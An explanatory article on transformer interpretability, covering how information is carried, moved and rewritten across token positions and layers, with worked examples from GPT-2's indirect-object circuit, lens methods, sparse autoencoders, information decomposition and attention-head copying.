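# How information is copied across token positions and layers in transformers

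## Positions, layers and what counts as a copy

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer updates all the vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. A model with 12 layers computes 120 vectors for a ten-token text, not counting the initial ones. Researchers often find the same piece of information, such as the fact that the text mentions someone called Mary, in many of these vectors.

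Because of this duplication, someone looking for where a model keeps a piece of information may find it in a dozen places, and deleting it from one of them may leave the model's output unchanged. The duplicates arise in a few ways, all of which follow from how a transformer computes.

### A grid of states

Language models such as GPT are decoder-only transformers: they process text from left to right and predict each token from the ones before it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the computation in a form that suits the question of copies. An embedding matrix, in effect a lookup table, supplies the starting vector x(i, 0) for the token at position i. Each layer l then makes two additions:

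m(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + Attnₗ[x(1, l−1), …, x(i, l−1)]

x(i, l) = m(i, l) + MLPₗ[m(i, l)]

The first addition comes from the attention block, which consists of several attention heads side by side. Each head assigns a weight to every position from 1 to i, multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the vector at position i. The causal mask prevents any position from receiving information from positions to its right. The second addition comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them and takes only the vector at position i as input. Current models also rescale the input of each block, which the equations omit. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix with one column for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called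 a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Each layer adds to x(i, l−1) rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at a position the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and writes to it. A state is the value of this sum after a given layer. The states form a grid, with positions running across and layers running upward. MLP blocks work within one column of the grid. Only attention moves information between columns, and it does so from left to right.

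The shape of the grid limits where a copy can be. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The sentence has 14 tokens, counting the comma, and so 168 states. The 12 states above "When" cannot contain the name Mary, because the causal mask blocks information from later tokens, which leaves 156 that could. At most 60 states, those above the last five tokens, can reflect that the name John occurs twice, because all the others are to the left of the second "John". The 13 states in the top row to the left of the last position cannot influence the next token, whatever information they contain, because no later layer reads them and the output matrix takes its input for this prediction from the last column.

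### Carried, moved and rewritten copies

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small handles this sentence and others of the same pattern. The model scored the right name above the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Copies arise in three ways as the model processes such a sentence, and only two involve attention heads.

The name "Mary" enters at position 2, and most of its copies in that column are carried copies. Elhage and colleagues write that information stays in the residual stream until some layer actively deletes it, so the name remains at layer after layer because nothing has overwritten it. Wang and colleagues took the state at a name's position just after the first MLP block, passed it through the matrix of a head from the tenth or eleventh layer, and converted the result to token scores. For each of the three heads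 they tried, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. These heads, near the top of the model, can therefore read a name in the form it had near the bottom. This suggests, but does not quite prove, that the name still has this form nine layers up.

Information in the residual stream persists across layers by default, but it can be lost. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading a direction and writing its negative.

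Carried copies also depend on one another. Erasing "Mary" from position 2 at the third layer also removes the name from the nine states above, unless something puts it back. A copy moved to another position is less dependent on the original. In Wang and colleagues' account, the three heads just mentioned, which they call name mover heads, work at the last position, above "to". These heads give "Mary" an attention weight of 0.59 on average and write the name into the last column, where the output matrix can turn it into a prediction. From then on, two columns contain the name, and changing one no longer affects the other. In lower layers, previous-token heads also copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went".

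At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads at the same position attend to "went", where the previous-token heads have left information about "John", and also write the signal. The two sets of heads compute the same fact by separate routes and add it to the same residual stream. The result is a rewritten copy, which need not lie along the same direction as the original. Unlike a carried copy, it can survive the loss of either route.

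### Decodable, sufficient, necessary

Finding "Mary" in the sixth-layer state at "store" could mean three things. The name is decodable there if a classifier can recover it from the state. The state is sufficient if inserting it into a run on another sentence is enough to produce the answer "Mary". The state is necessary if the model no longer gives that answer when the state is removed. None of these claims implies the others, and one is most likely to hold without the others when there are many copies of the name.

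Researchers usually test whether a property of the text can be decoded from a state by training a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict the property from that state. A probe can score well by memorizing which label goes with each word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that researchers therefore introduced control tasks, which assign random labels to words to show how much a probe can memorize. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to a state from an intermediate layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. These predictions are implausible in some models, and later researchers refined the method. Neither probes nor the logit lens show that the model uses the information they find.

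*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a chatbot that refuses some requests. If a probe on one layer predicts the refusals, refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the probed layer's state and the decision to refuse.

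The mismatch is easy to produce in practice, and it occurs in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count the objects in an image. The model's positions are image patches, plus one extra position from which it makes its prediction. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those states between images had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but swapping them changed the prediction from one object to two. This was one small model on a synthetic task, without a causal mask. Still, the final-layer patches that had no effect when swapped correspond exactly to the 13 top-row states of the Mary sentence.

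*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared reading a variable with intervening on it in six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. After only 1,000 training steps, a probe could separate the two values of the target variable almost perfectly at every size (a score of at least 0.990, where 0.5 is chance). The largest model's own answers started at 0.524 on the same kind of score. Adding the probe's direction to the state had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. This is a weak test of whether the models use the variable, because it adds a push of fixed size at only one site. Later layers may respond to a different direction from the one the probe found, or copies elsewhere may outweigh the push. The results do show that a probe's near-perfect score is poor evidence that adding its direction will change the answer.

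Showing that a state is sufficient or necessary for an output requires an intervention. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its states, then runs it on a second prompt with one state overwritten by the saved version and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap determines what the experiment tests. Take the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If a state from the Colosseum run makes the Louvre run answer "Rome", that state is sufficient to restore the answer. If a state from the Louvre run makes the Colosseum run stop answering "Rome", the state it replaced was necessary.

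When a model has two copies of the same information and needs only one, the copies behave like an OR gate. Restoring either copy is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because removing one has no effect. In an AND gate, each input is necessary but not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron there responds to the two words together. Removing either input breaks the completion, and restoring only one does not repair it. An experimenter who only restores activations, or only removes them, will therefore miss parts of one kind of circuit or the other.

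Ablation tests whether a component is necessary without using a second prompt. The researcher sets the component's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures how much the model's performance drops. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, since later components may rely on the average value, and they preferred averages taken over sentences with three unrelated names. An average preserves whatever the sentences have in common, so averaging over ordinary examples of the task would have left the signal "this name occurs twice" intact.

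In their early experiments, GPT-2 small still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP block other than the first, but it failed when they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first. The later blocks may be redundant, or each knockout may do a small amount of damage that adds up.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation can disagree in this way even in an idealized model where components add up and none compensates when another is removed. Patching replaces a component's value on the present input with its value on another input, while ablation removes its value from the total. Suppose two components each contribute −1 on the present input and +2 on the other, and the sign of their sum determines the decision. The sum on the present input is −2. Patching either component raises it to +1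 and flips the decision, while ablating either raises it only to −1 and leaves the decision unchanged.

A positive patching result can also mislead in two other ways. A state depends on everything in lower layers that fed into it, so patching the last position in a late layer is easily enough to change the output, because the state there already contains the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a risk of patching a single direction instead of a whole state. The direction may combine a component that distinguishes the two prompts but has no downstream effect with an unrelated component that does have one. The patch then works even though the model's own computation does not use that mechanism.

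The last tool, direct logit attribution, requires no intervention. The final state is a sum of component outputs, so each logit is a sum of their contributions. Multiplying one component's output by the output matrix gives its contribution to each token's logit. This identifies which components directly raised the logit for "Mary" in this run, but it omits their effects through later components and doesn't by itself show that a component is necessary or sufficient.

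### Redundancy in bits

Calling two states redundant means that they provide the same information, and information theory can state this exactly up to a point. The mutual information between a source S and a target T measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about T:

I(S; T) = Σ p(s, t) log₂ [p(s, t) / (p(s) p(t))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is in bits. Suppose a fair coin flip T is stored in two places, S₁ and S₂. Each matching pair of values of S₁ and T has probability 1/2, but would have probability 1/4 if S₁ and T were independent. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 1, so I(S₁; T) = 1 bit, and likewise for S₂. Together, S₁ and S₂ also give only 1 bit about T, because the second copy adds no information.

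Now let S₁ and S₂ be two independent coin flips and let T be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. All four pairs of S₁ and T have probability 1/4, so S₁ and T are independent, the logarithm is 0, and S₁ alone gives 0 bits about T. S₂ alone also gives 0 bits, but S₁ and S₂ together determine T and give 1 bit. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) compare the previous case to sending the same letter twice, and this one to sending a letter in cipher with the key in a separate envelope.

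The second case matters for copies in a transformer because a researcher who probes one state at a time will not find information that two states hold only jointly, however good the probe is.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, generalized from such examples. They split what two sources provide about a target into a redundant part R, unique parts U₁ and U₂, and a synergistic part Y that only the pair provides:

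I(S₁; T) = R + U₁

I(S₂; T) = R + U₂

I(S₁, S₂; T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + Y

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves R − Y, called co-information. It requires only ordinary mutual information, but it fails as a measure of redundancy because synergy can cancel redundancy out. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) shows this by combining the two examples so that the target has one bit of each kind, which makes R − Y zero.

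| Arrangement | Bits from S₁ | Bits from S₂ | Bits from both | Co-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bit in both places | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of two random bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| One bit of each kind | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy cancel out. Two sources that each provide a different bit would give the same numbers without any redundancy.

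There are three equations for four unknowns, so R has to be defined separately. Williams and Beer defined it as the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about each value of the target, averaged over those values. Critics soon objected that this compares quantities and ignores content. If the target is a pair of independent bits and each source provides one of them, the definition gives one bit of redundancy even though the sources share nothing. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since then, with no consensus. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) includes an example in which the redundancy of the same two sources is 0, about 0.21 or about 0.42 bits, depending on which of three measures is used.

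The dispute concerns only partial overlap. If each state alone provides everything that the two provide together, U₁ + Y and U₂ + Y must both be zero by the equations. As long as no part can be negative, R is then the whole amount under any definition. A name that a probe recovers almost without error from each of two states is close to this case. For vaguer properties, and for comparisons between whole components, the redundancy figure depends on the measure used.

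Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) make a comparison of the latter sort in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They recorded the size of each attention head's output while models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families generated 100 tokens, then decomposed the information in pairs of these time series. Heads in early and late layers were mostly redundant with one another, while heads in middle layers were mostly synergistic. Because the size of an output is only one number per token, the result concerns overlap in how active the heads are. Two heads could overlap in that sense without both writing "Mary".

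Mutual information also does not measure whether a copy is used, so a second copy counts in full even if no later layer reads it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore added noise to the heads and tested the models on mathematics problems. Noise in the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least, even less than noise in randomly chosen heads. Other heads may have compensated for the redundant ones, but the result would be the same if the redundant heads contributed little to mathematics anyway.

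## How information is carried from layer to layer

In GPT-2 small, the name "Mary" appears to keep the same form for nine layers. The skip connection, the step that adds each block's output to the existing state, makes this possible. If u(i, k) is everything that layer k adds at position i, the state after the last layer L is the state after any earlier layer l plus all the additions since then:

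x(i, L) = x(i, l) + u(i, l+1) + … + u(i, L)

Suppose a feature lies along a direction v in x(i, l). If later layers add nothing along v, or if their additions along v cancel out, the feature has its original strength after the last layer.

The feature can still become harder to find. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that states grow longer on average from layer to layer. Each block rescales its input, so if a component stays constant while the state doubles in length, it has half its former weight in the next block's input. A layer can also cancel the feature along v and write the same information along another direction, w. The information then survives, but a probe for v no longer detects it.

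### Changing coordinates

The logit lens assumes that directions stay fixed, and it sets all the later additions in the sum above to zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can fail badly. The lens works reasonably well for GPT-2, but on a sample text it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

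Even where the lens's predictions look plausible, they are skewed. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's predicted probability over many texts, for both the lens and the model's final layer. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure that is zero for identical distributions. The same comparison between the final layers of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size, gives only 0.0068 bits.

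One cause is that the later additions don't average to zero. A model can come to rely on their average as a constant, and leaving it out gives the output matrix an input unlike any it normally receives. The other cause is drift. The covariance matrix of a layer's states describes which directions vary most and which vary together, and Belrose and colleagues found that these matrices differ more when more layers lie between them. The architecture allows this drift because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, the residual stream has no built-in coordinate system. Each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to match the output matrix.

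The tuned lens corrects for both causes with a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector) for each layer:

TunedLensₗ(x) = LogitLens(Aₗx + bₗ)

The matrix Aₗ changes the coordinates, and the vector bₗ stands in for the average of the missing additions. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final predictions, while the model stays fixed. The lens's predictions were less biased and more accurate than the logit lens's in every model Belrose and colleagues tested.

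In Pythia 12B, the maps also show that the coordinates drift smoothly across layers, apart from two unusually large dimensions that appear at layer 4. A map trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a small loss of accuracy. The loss tends to be greater when the two layers' covariance matrices are less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). A feature can therefore look almost unchanged from one layer to the next but be unrecognizable 20 layers later.

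Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed another correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It takes its map from the model's own computation instead of training it to match predictions. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here, each entry tells how much one number in a final state changes when one number in an earlier state changes slightly. The lens averages these matrices over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onward, and over 1,000 prompts:

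Jₗ = E[∂x(t′, L) / ∂x(t, l)], with t′ ≥ t

JLensₗ(x) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗx))

W is the output matrix and norm is the model's final normalization. The averaging is meant to separate what a state generally inclines the model to say from how the model uses that state in one particular prompt.

The connection with the skip connection is easiest to see at a single position, where t′ = t. By the chain rule, the Jacobian is then a product with one factor for each later layer:

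∂x(t, L) / ∂x(t, l) = [I + D(L)] · [I + D(L−1)] · … · [I + D(l+1)]

Here D(k) is the Jacobian of layer k's addition with respect to the state it receives at that position, and the identity matrix I comes from the skip connection. Multiplying out the brackets gives I plus many terms for paths through one or more layers. The I term is the carried copy, which arrives unchanged. The other terms describe how later layers respond to the state, including any rewriting or cancellation. Setting Jₗ = I gives the logit lens, which therefore accounts only for the carried copy.

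Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. To answer one prompt with "red", the model first had to identify Mars. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only word fragments below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onward but did not show "Mars", because it is trained only to predict the model's output.

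In the first third of the model, the matrix of the tuned lens was effectively the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came from bₗ, which is the same for every input. Its better predictions there are therefore little evidence of what any particular state contains, which is a serious limitation for tracing copies. On prompts that required several steps, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either the tuned lens or the logit lens.

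The J-lens shows roughly how far the coordinates move. About a third of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens direction for a word is nearly perpendicular to that word's direction in the output matrix. The cosine between the two (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) rises to about 0.7 over the next fifth of the model's depth and approaches 1 in the final layers.

In the first third of the model, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these layers lack readable concepts or whether the lens fails to pick them up. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a reason to suspect the lens. Let f(x) be the average of the final states at the current and later positions, given the current state x. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian of f is exactly the slope of the best linear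 prediction of f(x) from x:

E[∂f/∂x] = Cov(f(x), x) · Cov(x)⁻¹

Real states are not Gaussian and f is not linear, and each of these introduces error. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B both errors are largest in the early layers and shrink toward the output. The lens could therefore miss information that is present in the early layers.

The J-lens may also do worse on small models. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that in the open model Gemma-3-4B-it, the J-lens shows answers a layer or two earlier than the logit lens. But *J Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in GPT-2 the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 barely helped, although 10 prompts had been enough for Sonnet 4.5. This is partly expected, since Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens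 to be the worst of the three at predicting the next token. But according to the post, it did worse than the logit lens even on the kind of task it is supposed to be best at.

### Features across layers

Lenses translate a state into vocabulary tokens, so they miss features that no single token describes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that avoids this restriction by approximating a state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has its own direction and ideally corresponds to one feature. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, which makes it hard to tell whether latents in adjacent layers represent the same feature.

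Lawson and colleagues instead trained one autoencoder on the states from every layer, treating each state as a separate training example. They worked mainly with Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and trained each autoencoder on a billion tokens. In the main experiments, the autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions and kept only the 32 strongest for each state. Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and remain on for the rest of the column, as it should if its feature stays in the residual stream along one direction.

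Lawson and colleagues subtracted each layer's mean from the states and found, as expected, that states at adjacent layers point in similar directions, more so in larger models. Most latents were active at several layers over a sample of 10 million tokens, but for a single token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token.

Lawson and colleagues measured this by treating the layer at which a latent is active as a random variable. For each latent, they computed the variance of this layer over all tokens. The average was 54% to 88% of the total variance over all latents, and this share broadly increased with model size. The variance for one latent on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of that latent's variance over all tokens.

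Both can be true, as in a made-up 12-layer model with six latents. The first latent is active at layer 1 for half the tokens and at layer 7 for the other half, the second at layers 2 and 8, and so on up to layers 6 and 12. On any one token, each latent is active at a single layer, so the variance is zero. Over all tokens, each latent is three layers away from its average layer, so the variance is 3² = 9. Together, the latents cover the 12 layers evenly, so the total variance is about 11.9. The first ratio is therefore 76% and the second is 0%, even though no feature lasts for more than one layer.

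Latents can be this short-lived even though adjacent states are so similar, partly because small changes add up. If each layer turns the state in a new direction and leaves a cosine of 0.9 between the old and new states, the cosine after ten layers is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The 32-latent limit also contributes, because a feature can keep its strength and still drop out of the top 32 when other features become stronger. An inactive latent therefore does not show that the model has erased the feature.

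Drifting coordinates could also make latents look short-lived, because a feature that changes direction will activate a different latent. Lawson and colleagues tested this by passing each state through a pretrained tuned lens before encoding it, which they expected to make latents active at more layers. It did so modestly for single tokens, but the ratio over all tokens fell to between 37% and 41%, and the overall pattern did not change. This suggests that drift is not the main reason for the short lifetimes, which would fit with other evidence that neurons write in a nearly fixed basis across layers. However, the test depends on the quality of the tuned lens, which corrected very little in Pythia's early layers if its matrices there are close to the identity, as they are in Sonnet 4.5.

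The autoencoders also left roughly a tenth of the variance unexplained in the Pythia states, 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. Long-lasting information could be in the unexplained part.

### Layers that cancel part of the previous one

Features could also be short-lived because later layers delete what earlier layers wrote, which happens in at least one four-layer language model. The output of a head in the first layer stays in the residual stream through the second layer, and then six heads in the third layer cancel about 90% of it by writing in the opposite direction. Hiding the first head's output from those six heads removes most of the cancellation, so they are responding to that output.

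Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a much more widespread version in larger models. They computed the cosine between everything a layer adds to the residual stream at a position, u(i, l), and what the next layer adds there, u(i, l+1). If each layer simply added to what earlier layers had written, this cosine should be zero or positive. Over about 100,000 tokens, it averaged about −0.2, and it was as low as −0.4 for some pairs of layers. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model.

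Patrawala and colleagues found the pattern in five of the seven model families they studied: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. It was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. The researchers suggest that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, may explain the two exceptions, but they did not test this.

Two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, almost never have a cosine below −0.1, so a cosine of −0.2 is substantial. Real additions are not random vectors, since each layer's additions tend to point in certain directions. Patrawala and colleagues accounted for this by pairing additions drawn independently from the two layers. A typical case of opposition was still about three standard deviations from the value expected for such pairs.

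But −0.2 is far from complete erasure. If the two additions have equal length, the second cancels only a fifth of the first along the first one's direction.

The opposition is learned during pretraining, so later fine-tuning cannot be the cause. In OLMo 7B, which has public training checkpoints, there was no consistent sign of it after 5% of training. By 21%, it had begun to appear in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread to more layers. It developed in the same way in two other OLMo models.

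A negative cosine could still arise without either layer responding to the other, for example if both respond to something in an earlier state. Patrawala and colleagues therefore changed how much of one layer's addition the next layer received, from none of it to twice the normal amount. The opposition grew roughly in proportion to the amount received. When the addition was removed, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing addition instead of against it, especially in early layers. This may partly explain why many models keep working after researchers delete a whole layer, although such large changes also put the model into states that don't occur in normal use.

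Patrawala and colleagues then tested whether a layer weakens all of the previous layer's addition or only parts of it. They computed the Jacobian of the next layer's addition, averaged it with its transpose to make it symmetric, and found the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. Along each of these directions, the matrix simply multiplies a vector by a number, the eigenvalue λ. If the input contains a small extra amount δ along such a direction, the layer adds about λδ, leaving about (1 + λ)δ in the residual stream. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer removes the extra amount completely, 0 means it leaves it unchanged, and positive values mean it reinforces it.

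The analysis covered the 50 directions that made up the largest share of each addition. For pairs of layers with opposition, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and around 0.5, meaning that the next layer removed some directions completely and strengthened others by half. For pairs without opposition, the eigenvalues clustered around 0, as they would if the skip connection simply carried everything upward. The 50 directions accounted for only a little over 15% of each addition's variance, so what happens to the rest is less clear.

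Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as "propose-and-reject", in which a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones. In their example, one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions at the token "202" in "1,808,202", and the next would keep only the millions.

Some of their other findings fit this account. In Llama 3.1 8B, opposition occurred at an average of 12.4 pairs of adjacent layers for a newline token, whose role depends heavily on the surrounding text, but at only 7.6 for the word "sustainability". The number of such pairs also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

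However, they did not test this interpretation directly. That would require decoding what a layer removes and checking whether it was a wrong guess. The removed content could equally be an intermediate result that only the next layer needs.

The same phenomenon might explain why so many latents are active at only one layer per token. However, Lawson and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia, which was not among the seven model families Patrawala and colleagues studied. Nobody has yet shown that the latents that disappear after one layer are the ones the next layer cancels.

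### Information left behind

Even a copy that lasts may serve no purpose. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to put numbers in ascending order. Of the 40 models they examined for this purpose, 17 needed both attention layers. The final state in these models is a sum of five parts, which are the token's embedding e and the outputs of the two attention blocks (a₁ and a₂) and the two MLP blocks (m₁ and m₂):

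x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

Gatmiry and colleagues deleted a₁ from the residual stream after the first MLP block had taken it as part of its input, so that nothing later could read it. In all 17 models, the predicted number stayed the same at 98.5% or more of the output positions. Whatever later layers needed from a₁ was already in m₁, in rewritten form. In the intact model, a₁ remains in the stream unless something cancels it, so a probe might well find the answer there, even though the model's decision hardly depends on that remaining copy.

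This was less true of m₁, which Gatmiry and colleagues deleted just before the output matrix, after the second layer had read it. In 12 of the 17 models, at least 91% of the predictions stayed the same, but in the other five only 2% to 47% did. Four of those five had the largest vocabulary in the experiment, 1,024 numbers. So models with the same design, trained on the same kind of task, can differ in whether they still use an old copy.

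In another toy experiment, a small transformer predicted the output of a random process in which the result of a coin flip affected the output only for a while. The result could still be decoded from the model's states long after it had stopped mattering. Removing it from the states at that stage did not affect the predictions, but removing it while it still mattered made them much worse.

Models with a narrower residual stream started to lose information about the coin flips only when they had many coins to track, and they lost the oldest flips first. This shows that training does not necessarily remove useless information while there is room for it. However, the experiment does not isolate storage within a column, because attention can fetch the result again from the earlier token.

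These results support lasting storage, but they come from tiny models on artificial tasks. The best example from a real language model is the name that stays readable for nine layers in GPT-2. GPT-2 is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no opposition between adjacent layers, so this example may be a poor guide to newer models.

The evidence for rewriting is compatible with long storage in those models, because adjacent layers cancel only part of each other's additions, and cancel less in the top third of the model. Most likely, some features persist for many layers while others last for only one. A single state does not show which features will persist, so a feature that a probe finds at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B may be gone at the next.

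## How attention heads copy information between positions

If an attention head copies a feature to another position, the feature can remain available there even after later layers erase it at the original position. One part of each head's computation determines how much the head reads from each position, and a second, separate part determines what it reads there and how it writes it.

### One head, step by step

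A head has four learned matrices. Two of them turn the state at each position into a query, W_Q x(i), and a key, W_K x(j), which are short vectors with dₕ numbers each. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score:

s(i, j) = (W_Q x(i)) · (W_K x(j)) / √dₕ

The softmax function turns the scores for positions 1 to i into attention weights a(i, j), which are positive and add up to 1. Researchers call this part the query-key or QK circuit. The remaining matrices form the output-value or OV circuit. W_V compresses each state into a value vector of dₕ numbers, and W_O expands it again to the full length of the residual stream. Position i receives

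h(i) = Σ a(i, j) W_O W_V x(j), summed over all j ≤ i

Suppose each state has four numbers and dₕ is 2. W_V keeps the first two numbers of a state, and W_O writes them into the third and fourth places. At position 2, the attention scores are 2.2 for position 1 and 0 for position 2, and softmax turns them into weights of about 0.9 and 0.1.

| Source | State | Value vector | After W_O | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
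| Position 1 | (3, 1, 5, 8) | (3, 1) | (0, 0, 3, 1) | 0.9 |
| Position 2 | (0, 2, 7, 4) | (0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0.1 |

Position 2 receives 0.9 · (0, 0, 3, 1) + 0.1 · (0, 0, 0, 2) = (0, 0, 2.7, 1.1). Changing the 5 and the 8 at position 1 would not change this vector as long as the attention weights stayed the same. So the head copies only a projection of the source state, and it writes the copy along different directions from the original.

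In a real model, W_V can read any dₕ directions, not just the first few coordinates. In GPT-2 small, dₕ is 64, so a head copies at most 64 of a state's 768 dimensions. Together, the 12 heads in a layer could in principle copy the whole state. They probably copy less, since *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that their combined output also has a low-rank structure.

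The OV circuit takes no input from the destination, so a head writes the same vector from a given source to every destination, scaled only by the attention weight. Elhage and colleagues found side effects of this in a model with a single attention layer. A head that attends to "keep" and promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

### Measuring copying from the weights

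If a head copies tokens, attending to a token should make the model more likely to output that token. This can be checked without running the model on any text, by multiplying the embedding matrix E, the two OV matrices and the output matrix W:

M = W · W_O · W_V · E

Each column of M corresponds to a token the head might attend to and lists how much attending to it would change the logit of every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarized it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is roughly a group of tokens that raise one another's logits, such as plural words. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the one-layer model, the eigenvalues were mostly positive for 10 of the 12 heads, which suggests that most of the heads were copying.

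Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but don't prove it. For example, in a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, attending to A might change A's logit by −1 and B's by +4, while attending to B changes A's logit by −2 and B's by +5. The matrix of these changes has eigenvalues 1 and 3, both positive, but attending to A makes A less likely.

The measure can also miss copying. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) explains why in terms of features. The embedding matrix supplies directions that mean "this token is X", and the output matrix supplies directions that mean "say X next". Positive eigenvalues therefore pick out heads that turn X into say(X). A previous-token head instead turns X into prev(X), meaning "the token before this one was X", which has its own direction. Such a head copies a great deal of information, but this may not show up in M. Some heads in slightly larger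 models copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than individual tokens. M also leaves out the QK circuit, so it doesn't show when a head attends to anything worth copying.

### Induction

Induction heads depend on previous-token heads. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has already appeared once in a text. When "D" comes up again, the model could predict "urs" by looking up what followed the first "D". But the causal mask prevents the state at the first "D" from containing "urs", so the information about "D" has to move right, to the position of "urs".

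A previous-token head at the first "urs" attends one position back to "D" and writes prev(D). In a later layer, an induction head at the second "D" produces a query that matches keys containing prev(D), so it attends to the first "urs". Its OV circuit then copies "urs" to the second "D" as say(urs). Of the two copies the circuit makes, only the second contains the answer, while the first is a label that lets the induction head find it.

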